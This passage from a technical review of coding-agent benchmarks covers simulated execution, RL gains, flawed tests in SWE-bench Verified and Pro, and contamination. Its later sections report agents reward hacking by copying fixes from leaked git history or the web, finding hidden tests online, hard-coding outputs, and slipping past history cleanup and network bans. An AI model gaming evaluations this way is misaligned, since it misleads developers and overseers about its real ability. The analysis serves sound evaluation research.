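Sun, Song and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-World*, tried to do without containers by having language models predict what the code would do.

In SWE-World, the agent searches, reads and edits real files, because these operations need no special setup. But when it runs a program or a test, a language model predicts the output, including any error messages. When the agent submits its patch, a second model writes a report predicting the results of the hidden tests, then gives a reward of 1 or 0. Sun and colleagues trained both models on records of agents working in real containers.

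This avoids storing and maintaining containers, and it allows training on projects that nobody has managed to build. SWE-rebench V2 lost most of its selected pull requests at the building step, so a method that skips this step could use far more of GitHub.

The simulators' predictions can be wrong. If a simulator invents an error message, the agent may spend the rest of the attempt on a problem that does not exist. If the final report is wrong, training rewards a broken patch or punishes a good one. To make the predictions more accurate, Sun and colleagues show the simulators the reference patch, which the agent can't see. That should help when the agent's fix resembles the reference patch. A correct fix that works differently is harder to judge by comparison, though real tests could accept it.

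Sun and colleagues report that training this way works at least as well as training with real execution. Their 32-billion-parameter model reached 55.0% on SWE-bench Verified. Its score rose to 68.2% when it made eight attempts at each task and the simulated test runner picked the best one. The second figure needs more caution because, as Sun and colleagues describe it, the test runner's input includes the hidden tests and the reference patch, which someone fixing a new bug wouldn't have.

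SWE-MiniSandbox, which Li and colleagues used for their experiments, removes the containers but still runs the real code, so the agent sees real error messages and real tests decide the reward. It doesn't need a separate container image for each task, but the project's dependencies still have to work, so it doesn't help with repositories that nobody can build. Li and colleagues also warn that pass rates may differ slightly between sandbox systems and operating system kernel versions. For training, this variation is a much smaller loss of accuracy than replacing the tests with predictions.

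### How much reinforcement learning adds

Most coding agents go through supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, so comparing the original model with the finished agent measures the combined effect of both stages. In SWE-World, fine-tuning on recorded attempts raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 6.2% to 52.0%, and reinforcement learning added only 3 percentage points. Reinforcement learning raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 25.6% after fine-tuning to 30.0%.

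Fine-tuning comes first partly because reinforcement learning works poorly on a model that almost always fails. At a success rate of 6.2%, about 60% of groups of eight attempts would contain no success if every task were equally hard. The true share would be higher, because successes tend to cluster on the easier tasks. Fine-tuning raises the success rate, which gives reinforcement learning enough successes to compare.

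Reinforcement learning on software tasks added even less to Yang and colleagues' model. In a preliminary experiment, fine-tuning alone brought the model to 49.9% on SWE-bench Verified. It scored 49.8% just before the software stage of its reinforcement learning, and 50.8% after it practised writing repairs graded by another language model. The finished model, which had also trained with real test runs, scored 50.2%. Differences this small could be due to chance. The software training may have helped in ways this benchmark does not measure, but there is no sign of a large gain.

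The fine-tuning data partly explains why so little was left to gain. Many of the recorded attempts came from Qwen3-Coder, which has 480 billion parameters, while Yang and colleagues' model has 30 billion. A small model can improve quickly by copying a much stronger one. A company training one of the strongest models has no such model to copy, so it has to rely more on its own model's attempts.

Li and colleagues found a clearer benefit from reinforcement learning. Qwen3-14B scored about 23% without further training. Two methods of supervised fine-tuning raised its score to 28.1% and 30.7%, and GRPO raised it to 36.4%. These were separate training runs with different data, so the difference of about 6 to 8 points between fine-tuning and GRPO doesn't exactly measure what reinforcement learning contributes. The untrained model also used different scaffolds, which alone can change a score.

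Beam's case is closer to that of a leading developer. Its supervised stage was short and used attempts by an earlier version of the same model, mainly to teach it the right formats and ways of reasoning. Nearly all its practice came from reinforcement learning. Beam's score on DeepSWE, a benchmark of software tasks, rose from 35% to 41% over the last fifth of the run, when Reflection introduced harder software tasks. Beam also did better than the fine-tuned version when both wrote answers of similar length.

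Some of what Beam learned seems to have carried over to other work. Its science and mathematics scores did not fall during a part of the run when it trained only on software. It had no web-search training tasks until 83% of the way through the run, but by then its score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, had risen from 50.1 to 57.9. Training over that period also included mathematics and science tasks, so the gain can't be attributed to software training alone.

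## When tests reject correct solutions and accept wrong ones

Developers who add a test to a pull request want to confirm that their own change works. They know how the change is written, so the test can call its new functions by name and compare its output word for word. A maintainer will also read the code before merging it, so the test doesn't have to catch every possible mistake. Benchmarks and training runs use the same test to grade patches from agents that have never seen the change, and nobody reads those patches.

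In its audit of SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI sorts the resulting faults into four kinds. Here, "prompt" means the task description the agent receives.

| Defect | What is wrong | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests enforce implementation details that the prompt doesn't give | False rejection |
| Underspecified prompt | The prompt leaves out requirements that the tests check and a solver couldn't reasonably infer | False rejection |
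| Low-coverage tests | The tests check too little of the requested feature | False acceptance |
| Misleading prompt | The prompt points to the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests | False rejection |

A misleading prompt can cause a test to reject a correct solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from the OpenLibrary project that asked for one space where the hidden test expected two, so an agent that followed the instructions failed. Wrong solutions can also pass when tests cover too little of the requested behavior. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a task from flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, that asks for a new cache. The tests check only what happens when something goes wrong, so a cache that never stores anything passes.

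### Two tasks that reject correct fixes

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified gives an example of an overly strict test from Pylint, a Python code checker. Pylint includes pyreverse, a program that draws diagrams of a project's classes. In the issue behind the task pylint-4551, a user complains that pyreverse ignores type hints, which are annotations in Python code for the kind of value a variable holds. For a parameter written as `a: str = None`, the user wants the diagram to show `a : String`.

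An agent could add this in several places, for instance inside the code that already collects each class's attributes. The developer who fixed the issue wrote a new function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden test file imports it:

`from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node`

The issue never mentions the name `get_annotation`. If the agent's patch has no function with that name in the expected file, Python stops at this line with an import error and runs none of the tests in the test file. The patch would then score zero even if it produced a perfect diagram.

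The same audit uses sympy-18199 to show what happens when a prompt covers only part of what the tests check. SymPy's function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` looks for numbers x whose nth power leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. According to the issue, the function misses the answer 0 when a is a multiple of p. For example, `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)` should include 0 among its answers, because 17 × 17 and 0⁵ both leave a remainder of 0 when divided by 17. Adding a short check fixes this.

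But the pull request had fixed three issues, and the benchmark took its prompt from only one of them. The tests cover all three, including support for values of p that aren't prime, such as 15. OpenAI found that models often made the described fix correctly and then failed the tests for the other two issues. Studying the repository more closely would not have shown them what else the pull request changed. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) similarly defines a task as underspecified if a solver could infer the necessary information only from the patches.

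### How many tasks are faulty

OpenAI examined the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers judged 59.4% of these tasks defective. Of the 138 tasks, 35.5% had overly strict tests, 18.8% had tests for functionality not mentioned in the prompt, and 5.1% had other problems.

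The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks that were hard for o3, which make up 27.6% of the benchmark. That is 82 flawed tasks, or 16.4% of all 500. The share for the whole benchmark is at least that high, because the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks. Their tests accepted o3's solutions but might reject other correct ones. The audit also started from failures, which makes it hard to find tests that are too weak, since weak tests tend to produce passes. All 82 tasks had passed OpenAI's 2024 screening, which was meant to remove such tasks.

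The audit of Pro, published in July 2026, used an automatic filter to read the prompts, tests and earlier attempts for all 731 public tasks, and flagged 286 as suspicious. Agents based on Codex then examined these in working copies of the repositories, where they could run the tests and read nearby code to help them tell whether a solver could have worked out the missing details. A researcher made the final decision on each task and found 200 broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review, five engineers examined each of the 286 tasks and found 249 broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. The two reviews differed most on low-coverage tests, which the engineers chose as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in 4.1%.

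Other audits of Pro have used different methods. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, gave two language models the prompt and the tests, without the reference patch, and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. They flagged a task only if both answers were no. On 206 tasks with known answers, this method flagged 89% of those whose tests human audits had found too strict and 4% of those known to be fine. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) had a language model score each task's tests from 0 to 100 and kept tasks that scored at least 80. Dan and colleagues, from Scale AI and Reflection, repaired the benchmark. Their 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing the faults that automated audits had flagged. When they rewrote a prompt, a second engineer checked it by solving the task from the new text alone.

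| Audit of Pro's 731 public tasks | What it counted | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, agents | Any of the four defects | 200 (27.4%) |
| OpenAI, engineers | Any of the four defects | 249 (34.1%) |
| Aggarwal and Hu | Tests stricter than the prompt | 258 (35.3%) |
| *SWEPatchTest* | Test quality score below 80 | 270 (36.9%) |
| Dan and colleagues | Tasks repaired or removed | 480 (65.7%) |

The last figure is high mainly because it includes 223 tasks where only the grading files changed, for example to run fewer irrelevant tests. Excluding these leaves 257 tasks, about 35%, which is close to the other counts. The audits may still have found different tasks despite the similar totals, and all of the audits relied on language models for at least part of the work.

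The files used for grading can also cause false rejections, even when the prompt and tests are sound. In another flipt task, every correct patch had to update a settings file. The hidden test patch changed the same file, so the grader could not apply the test patch on top of the agent's changes. Dan and colleagues found that this kind of conflict had made 44 runs by Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3, an open model, fail.

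A patch rejected by an overly strict test may still be wrong. To check this, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests they had flagged on Verified, then regraded 2,186 failed patches from the benchmark's top 30 submissions, and 61% passed. In one of their examples, Django's date-selection widget crashed when someone submitted an enormous year. The issue only called for stopping the crash, but the test required the widget to return exactly `"0-0-0"`. A patch that returned what the user had submitted, as the widget already did for other invalid dates, would fail.

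Loosening a test can also make it accept wrong patches. On tasks that neither model had flagged, Claude chose to leave all the tests unchanged. When Aggarwal and Hu made it loosen them anyway, 29% of the patches that had failed now passed. Some of the 61% are therefore probably wrong too, but the gap between the two figures suggests that many of the rejected patches were correct.

### Wrong patches that pass

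Weak tests are harder to find by reading, because a test can look sensible and still miss a particular mistake. Dan and colleagues classified only 34 Pro tasks as having insufficient tests, but lenient tests were much more common in an informal audit of 100 randomly chosen Pro tasks, in which Claude read the tests. In one task, from the forum software NodeBB, users should have been able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supplied an email address.

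A more reliable method is to look for inputs that passing patches handle incorrectly. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write extra tests for SWE-bench tasks and looked for patches that gave different results from the reference patch. Two of the researchers then checked the differences by hand.

One of their examples comes from Seaborn, a Python library for drawing charts. To resolve the issue, an agent had to make a curve-fitting function handle missing values in its inputs, x and y. The original test had missing values in both. One agent's patch removed the missing values from x and y separately, then raised an error if the two lists differed in length. It passed the original test but failed when only x had a missing value.

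On Verified, the extra tests exposed gaps in 26 tasks. Of 584 patches that had passed those tasks, 92 were wrong. The researchers also found errors in the program that reads test results from the log. For example, when a Django test's output ran over two lines, the program could read a comment as the test's name. Correcting such errors exposed 79 wrong patches on Verified. Together, the two methods found 169 wrong patches.

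In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) studied 877 passing patches from three agents. They first ran each project's full test suite, instead of only the test files that the pull request changed, and found that 68 of the patches (7.8%) had broken something elsewhere in the project.

They then used a tool called PatchDiff, in which a language model writes tests that pass with one patch and fail with another. It found that 29.6% of the 877 patches behaved differently from the reference patch. In one SymPy task, the program wrongly reported imaginary coordinates when a user created an ordinary point with a certain setting off. The reference patch corrected the check for imaginary numbers. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever the setting was off, which stopped the false error but also allowed points with imaginary coordinates.

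A difference from the reference patch isn't always a mistake, so Wang and colleagues examined 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 certainly wrong and 4 correct, but couldn't decide about the other 51. Counting only the certain mistakes, they estimated that 11% of all passing patches were wrong and that accepting them had raised the agents' scores by about 6 percentage points. If all the undecided patches were wrong too, the share would be closer to 30%.

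A newer study, *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), found more wrong patches among stronger agents. It had a language model write tests for code around the reference patch that existing tests didn't reach. The model then wrote subtly wrong versions of the reference patch, and for each one that still passed, it added a test to catch the mistake. It also loosened tests that rejected correct alternatives. The revised tests rejected 19.8% of the passing patches from the top 30 agents on Verified (2,184 of 11,041). The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, dropping it to fifth place.

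This procedure showed that the tests could be strengthened for about half the tasks in Verified and a similar share of a 150-task sample from Pro. Pro's tasks were much harder for agents at the time, but their tests were apparently no better at catching mistakes.

Some of these rejections are open to dispute. In one Django task, the agent has to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, which can only hold text. The reference patch converts the password to text first. In 25 cases, an agent's patch left out this step and still passed, because the original test used a password that was already text. The *SWE-ABS* tests also use passwords that aren't text, such as numbers, and those patches fail. But Yu, Cao and colleagues' summary of the issue doesn't mention numeric passwords. A careful developer might have thought of them, or might reasonably call the new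 test too strict.

The corrections for strict and weak tests are similar in size. Aggarwal and Hu calculate that accepting the patches that passed their looser tests would add 33 to 60 solved tasks to each top-30 submission, or about 7 to 12 percentage points. The *SWE-ABS* tests lower scores by 14.6 points on average. The two studies took their submissions from the leaderboard at different times, so the figures can't be added directly. Still, they suggest that a published score could be roughly right while many of the individual results behind it are wrong.

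### What the errors do to a score

Let p be the share of tasks that an agent truly solves, b the share of correct solutions that the tests reject, and a the share of wrong solutions that they accept. Then:

observed pass rate = (1 − b)p + a(1 − p)

The first part counts correct solutions that pass, and the second counts wrong ones that pass.

According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, the company Datacurve estimated both error rates for Pro and for its own benchmark, DeepSWE, using 30 random tasks from each. Ten model configurations attempted each task three times, and a language model judged whether each patch solved the problem. According to its judgments, Pro's tests rejected correct solutions 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time. For DeepSWE, the figures were 1.1% and 0.3%.

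Datacurve has an interest in DeepSWE looking good, and its judge can also make mistakes. *SWEPatchTest* offers some independent support, since its quality filter kept 110 of 113 DeepSWE tasks but only 461 of 731 from Pro. VentureBeat's wording also leaves some doubt about whether the 24% is a share of correct solutions or of all attempts. Treating it as a share of correct solutions, with b = 0.24 and a = 0.085, gives these scores:

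| True success rate | Correct solutions that pass | Wrong solutions that pass | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.6% | 7.7% | 15.3% |
| 60% | 45.6% | 3.4% | 49.0% |
| 80% | 60.8% | 1.7% | 62.5% |
| 100% | 76.0% | 0% | 76.0% |

With these error rates, agents with a true success rate below about 26% score higher than they should, and agents above it score lower. The errors also make agents look more alike. Two agents with true success rates of 60% and 80% would score only 13.5 points apart.

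The formula treats a and b as the same for every agent, but they differ between agents. An agent that happens to choose the names and messages the tests require will have fewer correct solutions rejected. False rejections also cluster in certain tasks. The Pylint test rejects every patch without a `get_annotation` function, while a task with sound tests may reject no correct patches. Repeating the evaluation doesn't average these errors away, because the same tests reject the same patches each time.

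Suppose eight training rollouts all fix the Pylint issue correctly, but only one names its new function `get_annotation`. Under GRPO, that rollout gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each. Training then makes the seven correct fixes less likely, even though they differ from the rewarded one only in a name that the agent could not have known it needed.

### How a model can score 80% when 30% of tasks are broken

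If broken tasks were impossible to pass, the highest possible score on Pro would be about 70%. The 80.3% in OpenAI's audit is well above that, and also above the 76% that a perfect agent would score with Datacurve's error rates.

A score of 80.3% means passing 587 of the 731 tasks. By the agents' count, 531 tasks are sound and 200 are broken, so a model with this score must have passed at least 56 of the broken ones, or 28%. By the engineers' count, 482 are sound and 249 are broken, so it must have passed at least 105 of the broken ones, or 42%. The highest self-reported score, 89.9%, would require passing at least 63% of the broken tasks by the agents' count, or 70% by the engineers' count.

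Low-coverage tests explain some of these passes, because they make a task easier. The engineers judged low coverage to be the main fault in 9.4% of tasks, or about 69. Even if the model that scored 80.3% passed all of these, its score would still require 36 passes from the other 180 broken tasks, which had a different main fault.

Strict tests also don't reject every solution. An agent may choose the exact error message or order that a test requires because it is the usual choice. On Verified, Aggarwal and Hu found that the top 30 submissions resolved an average of 31% of the tasks whose tests they had flagged as too strict, compared with 88% of the others. The gap remained large among tasks of similar difficulty.

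Some agents may also know the answer already or find it online. GPT-5.2 solved 31 Verified tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, its reasoning included a parameter that the tests required but the prompt did not explicitly specify.

Passing a broken task is therefore weak evidence of programming skill. The agent may have passed because the tests were too easy, because it guessed a hidden detail, or because it had seen the original fix. Any score above roughly 70% on the original Pro must include such passes, and a model can improve on these tasks without becoming a better programmer.

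Repairing the tasks shows that faulty tasks also caused many of the remaining failures. Claude Opus 5 resolves 99.4% of the 642 tasks in Dan and colleagues' revised version of Pro. One repaired task, from the security scanner vuls, asks the agent to list the applications installed on a Mac. When an application's name couldn't be read, agents followed the original prompt and reported `Sample.app`, but the hidden test expected `Sample`. None of the configurations tested on the original version had solved this task. Once the prompt included an instruction to remove the `.app` ending, all five systems that Dan and colleagues compared on the task solved it. In a group of 27 tasks with repaired prompts, every configuration had failed 18 before the repair, and all the leading systems now solve 15 of those 18.

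The revised benchmark is also easier in some ways. Dan and colleagues removed 89 tasks, and most of the 119 repairs for unstated requirements added a detail that the tests check, such as an exact value or a function's inputs. The original fixes predate the models, so some passes may still come from memory.

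## Solutions the agent remembers or looks up

Most coding benchmarks consist of bugs that someone has already fixed in public. The model may have read the fix during training, which researchers call contamination, or the agent may find it during the task, in the repository's history or on the web. Looking up a fix leaves evidence in the rollout, which records every command, but remembering one usually doesn't.

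### What models remember

The Verified task django-14725, one of the nearly impossible ones that GPT-5.2 solved, is an exception. Its hidden tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task doesn't mention. OpenAI found that name in the model's reasoning, along with a guess that Django had added the parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2 and a note that the code it was given might be older. Django did add it in version 4.1. A programmer who had never seen that version would have had little chance of picking the same name.

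OpenAI looked for such memories across the whole benchmark by having GPT-5 prompt GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task. GPT-5 had the task's identifier, description, reference patch and tests. It got 15 turns per task and could change its approach after each reply, for instance by rewording the question or writing the first words of the other model's answer. A judge model rated how much new information about the task each reply contained. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much.

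All three models reproduced details of some tasks, but the published examples vary in strength as evidence of memorization. Gemini received only the identifier django-11099 and returned the substance of the issue and the corrected pattern for valid usernames. The identifier contains no reference to usernames, so the model must have learned the connection. GPT-5.2-Chat received part of an issue title about a missing username and wrote the new condition exactly, including a check for a missing password that the title did not mention. Claude quoted several lines from the astronomy library Astropy, along with the comment above them. Those lines were in the old code, and the fix deletes them. The quotation therefore proves that Claude had seen Astropy's source, but it is weaker evidence that Claude had seen the fix.

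Verbatim recall shows that a text was in the training data, but not how much it raised a model's score. OpenAI published examples of recall, but not the share of tasks that each model remembered. GPT-5 could also see the answer while it asked its questions, whereas an agent at work sees only the issue and the code. A model that can recite a one-line fix might have written the same line without having seen it, and a model that can't recite a patch may still remember a useful detail, such as a parameter name. OpenAI reports evidence that models succeed more often on problems they have seen, but gives no figure for the difference.

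Measuring the effect requires tasks that the model can't have seen, or a test that only memory can help with. In one such test, a model gets the issue text without the repository and has to name the file that needs changing. Models often name the right file for Verified tasks, and do worse on some projects outside the benchmark. But popular projects appear many times in training data whether or not a benchmark uses them, and an issue may mention the file. The test therefore can't measure how far a resolved rate would fall without memory.

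SWE-bench-Live uses more recent issues than Verified, and the model that Li and colleagues trained with their replay method scored about 6 points lower on it. Memory could explain the gap, but so could harder tasks or worse tests. Comparing one model's scores on tasks from before and after its training data ended would be more informative. A sudden drop after that date would suggest that the model was relying on memory, if models with later training data did not show the same drop.

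### Fixes left in the repository's history

Git, the program that tracks a project's changes, keeps every saved version (a commit) in a hidden folder beside the code. Restoring an older version of the code doesn't remove later commits from this folder. An agent can list them with one command and print the fix with another.

According to the US standards institute NIST, users of SWE-bench Verified discovered agents doing this in 2025. SWE-bench's maintainers then removed the later commits from its containers, but other benchmarks still had them. According to *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), the code that built the containers for SWE-bench Multilingual removed them only from the Python projects. Some task descriptions also gave the number of the pull request, which an agent could use to find the right commit. Removing the later commits lowered Claude Opus 4.7's score on the 300 tasks by 8 points and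 Kimi 2.6's by 5. None of the eight models tested did better afterwards.

SWE-bench Pro had the same fault. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) ran models on the benchmark's public tasks in both the original containers and cleaned ones. The agents had no internet access, so apart from chance, only the history can explain the difference.

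| Model | Original containers | Later commits removed | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder Next | 57.75% | 43.39% | −14.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.45% | 50.58% | −6.87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.67% | 50.01% | −3.66 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.90% | 56.58% | −3.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.58% | 53.70% | −0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.00% | 54.50% | +0.50 |

Qwen3-Coder Next scores as well as Claude Opus 4.6 in the original containers but 7 points lower in the cleaned ones. Scores for most of the other models in the study changed by about a point or less.

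Gupta and colleagues also counted the successful attempts in which the agent had printed the exact commit with the fix. For GPT-5.4, these made up 5.33% of all tasks, more than the 3.32 points it lost, so it could probably have solved some of them without seeing the fix. For Opus 4.6, they made up 4.67%, less than the 6.87 points it lost. The count excludes other ways of finding the same information, such as reading a later commit that contains the same edit.

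Advice that is reasonable for a programmer can make the problem much worse. Gupta and colleagues told four Qwen models to read a file's history before editing it. In the original containers, this instruction raised Qwen3.6 27B's score from 51.4% to 66.8%. With the usual prompt and cleaned containers, the model scored 49.7%. The comparison doesn't include the new instruction with cleaned containers, so some of the gain could come from legitimate use of older commits. But Gupta and colleagues estimate that the leaked commits added 23 points under that instruction, enough to explain the whole gain.

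Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, removed SWE-bench Pro from its Coding Agent Index in June 2026. Some models had copied solutions from the commit history, The Decoder reports. After the company replaced the benchmark with DeepSWE, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and passed Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which scored 73. The change in scores doesn't show how much the copying had affected them, because DeepSWE also has different tasks.

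### Fixes on the web

In Cursor's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain had a model read the records of 731 SWE-bench Pro attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 with internet access, without telling it which attempts had passed. The model found that in 57% of the attempts, the agent had found the merged pull request or the corrected file on the web and copied the fix almost word for word. In 9%, the agent had taken the fix from the repository's history. The agent had retrieved the fix in 63% of the successful attempts.

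An agent can sometimes tell from its environment that a solution already exists. In one task, the agent tried to reproduce a 2019 bug in jq, a program for processing data, with the copy of jq on the machine. The bug didn't appear because that copy was newer than the fix. The agent concluded that someone had already solved the problem and looked for the solution. Another agent found a copy of SWE-bench online, with its hidden tests and reference patches.

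Jain then reran the benchmark without the old history and with network access only for installing packages. Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, from 74.7% to 54.0%.

These drops are smaller than one might expect from the 63%. A score of 87.1% means about 637 solved tasks, and 63% of those is about 401 tasks where the agent had retrieved the answer, but it lost only about 103 tasks in the stricter setup. If the audited attempts were typical, Opus 4.8 could solve roughly three-quarters of those 401 tasks without looking up the fix, although it may have remembered some of the answers. Some of the 103 lost tasks may also have required documentation from the web.

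On SWE-bench Multilingual, the same restrictions changed how fast models seemed to be improving:

| Model and effort setting | Open access | Restricted access | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.80% | 80.47% | 4.3 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |

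Opus 4.8 leads Opus 4.6 by almost 15 points with open access and by 6 points with restricted access. More than half of the apparent progress therefore depended on what the models could access during the test.

The studies disagree about which models look up answers. Jain found that Opus 4.6 lost less than a point on Pro without history or the web, while Gupta and colleagues found that it lost almost 7 points when only the history was removed. According to Datacurve figures in AI Engineer's account of a conference talk, Opus 4.6 tried to recover the fix from the history in 25% of the attempts examined, and GPT models never did. But Gupta and colleagues found GPT-5.4 printing the fix in dozens of successful attempts. The prompt and scaffold probably explain part of the disagreement, so a model's lookup rate in one setup is a poor guide to its rate in another. Jain, for example, saw more lookups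 when the prompt included an instruction to keep working without stopping.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) reports that a manual check found no case of an agent looking up the fix for a SWE-bench task, although the agents, which included Claude Sonnet 4.5, were free to use the web. Web access made up less than 1% of their actions, but that figure alone wouldn't rule out lookups, since one request is enough to fetch a patch.

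### What the remedies cost

Cleaning the history takes little work, but some methods remove too much. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) and Jain both replace the whole history with a single commit and restore the original for grading. The agent then can't use old commits to learn why code was written a certain way, as developers often do. Gupta and colleagues delete only the history after the task's date, so there seems to be little reason to remove more. CAIS also leaves the original history in a hidden folder inside the container, where an agent that searched the whole disk might find it.

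Banning commands is cruder. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) forbids `git log` and `git show`. Where the scaffold can't block these commands, the paper counts any successful attempt that used one as a failure, which penalises an agent that only read old commits. The ban also doesn't cover `git cherry-pick`, which copies a commit's changes into the current code. Composer 2.5 used that command in one of Jain's examples.

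Removing the fix from the repository's history doesn't help much if the agent can download it. In a case from *SWE-Journey* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol fetched the commit with the fix from the public repository and copied a module from it into the project. It then compared checksums to confirm that the two files were identical. Poolside, which trains coding models, reports in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that after removing the leftover history from its copy of Pro, it found that its agent had several less obvious ways to cheat.

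Evaluators can also restrict the agent's network access. CAIS blocks GitHub's addresses, but the agent can still reach other sites that might hold a copy of the solution. Jain blocks everything except package registries, the sites from which programmers install libraries. If the project is itself a library, the agent can still find the fix in a later release on the registry.

Taking the agent offline makes some tasks harder for reasons unrelated to programming. *Yet Even Less* acknowledges that issues may contain links or screenshots the agent can no longer open. Products such as Codex and Claude Code also increasingly include web search, as *BeyondSWE* (2026) points out, so an offline score describes a more limited tool than the one people use. As a compromise, *MemDev-Bench* (2026) leaves the network on for installing packages and for tasks that need outside services, but instructs the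 agent never to use it as a source of answers. Someone still has to check that the agent obeys.

Artificial Analysis now uses such checks. Its *Coding Agent Index Methodology* describes a benchmark of 132 unreleased tasks from the company Cognition, on which agents have internet access. A program scans each attempt and scores it zero if the agent opened the original pull request or fetched the published solution. A language model reviews the less clear cases. Agents can still use the web normally, but the reviews cost money and the reviewing model can make mistakes. Reading an agent's commands also can't show whether the agent already knew the solution.

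Evaluators can keep a model from relying on remembered solutions by testing it on issues from after its training data ended. SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live keep collecting new issues for this purpose, since the next model may have trained on this month's tasks. Scores from different months are hard to compare if the difficulty changes. New tasks also don't stop an agent from looking up the solution, because the pipelines build each task from a merged fix, which is already online.

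Private code deals with both problems, as long as it stays private. Cursor prefers its internal benchmark, CursorBench, partly because agents tested on it can use the web as they would in real work. SWE-bench Pro's private tasks have the same advantage. But outsiders can't audit private tasks for defects the way they audited Pro's public ones. Cursor also sells a model that it tests on CursorBench, so readers have to trust the company's tests as well as its results.

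The remaining option is to write new tasks. When OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of Pro, it called for benchmarks that experienced developers build for testing models. Agents can't remember or find an earlier fix for such tasks because none exists, but people have to write and check each one, and OpenAI describes privately authored evaluations as resource-intensive. The protection also ends if the solutions become public. Benchmark authors often put a canary string, a unique piece of text, in their files so that AI developers can filter those files out of training data. But agents can search the web for that string to find the published answers, so Artificial Analysis tells its reviewing model to watch for such searches.

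*SWE-Journey* applies the same idea with less effort. It starts from a public task and adds newly generated requirements, so an agent that copies the old fix completes only the first part.

### Real developers look things up too

A programmer who finds that a newer version of a library already fixes a bug should usually copy the fix, because reinventing it would waste time and might introduce new mistakes. From this point of view, an agent that searches GitHub first is doing its job well, and a benchmark that forbids searching measures an artificial skill.

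The objection is right about the behaviour, but it doesn't make the score valid. People use benchmark results to predict how an agent will do on their own bugs, most of which nobody has fixed yet. Solving a historical task by finding its pull request is little evidence of how an agent will do when there is no pull request to find. Jain makes a similar distinction. Broad access is fine in an evaluation of how well agents use the material around a codebase, but it changes what the score means in one meant to measure bug fixing.

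The objection does count against banning the web and the history altogether. Artificial Analysis gives its reviewing model a more useful rule, which separates finding the answer to the task from finding the knowledge needed to work it out. Under this rule, an agent may read a library's documentation and then write the code, or look for the solution, fail to find it and solve the problem anyway.

GPT-5.6 Sol did both kinds of searching in *SWE-Journey*. On one task, it copied the published Ansible module outright. On another, a generated requirement called for new controls for a chart's axis labels, and the model consulted newer code from the plotting library Matplotlib, as a developer might well do.

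## What happens when training rewards shortcuts

An agent that copies a published fix during a benchmark run inflates one score, but copying during training earns a reward, and the next update makes the agent more likely to copy on other tasks too.

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the grader or the environment instead of doing the intended task. A coding agent can do this by retrieving the solution from the web or from files left in the container. It can also alter the tests, or the software that runs them, so that a broken patch passes, or fit its code to the tests it can see. For example, an agent asked to make `parse_duration` accept minutes might hard-code 300 as the result for `"5m"`, so the function still fails on `"6m"`.

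*The Verification Horizon* classifies reward hacking as a special case of false acceptance, but better tests can't catch all of it. A copied fix, for example, is usually correct code, so it passes even good tests. To find it, someone has to review the agent's actions as well as its patch.

### What a shortcut earns

In the earlier GRPO example, two of eight rollouts passed by solving the task. Each got an advantage of +1.73, and each failure got −0.58. Suppose a third rollout now passes by a shortcut. The mean reward rises to 0.375 and the standard deviation to about 0.484, so each of the three passes gets (1 − 0.375) / 0.484, or about +1.29, and each of the five failures gets about −0.77. Training now reinforces the shortcut as strongly as the two real solutions, and reinforces those solutions less than before.

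The effect is stronger on hard tasks. If seven honest attempts fail and one shortcut passes, the shortcut gets an advantage of +2.65 and each honest attempt gets −0.38. The model would have learned nothing from this group without the shortcut, so all it learns is to take the shortcut.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how repeated training against a flawed grader may turn a trick that exploits one task into a general habit of pursuing whatever the grader rewards.

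### How often one model took shortcuts

The Qwen team had an automated reviewer read Qwen-Turbo's rollouts on its training tasks and label seven kinds of suspicious behaviour. The team had already removed later commits from the repositories and switched off network access for tasks that didn't need it. Overall, 59.99% of the rollouts passed.

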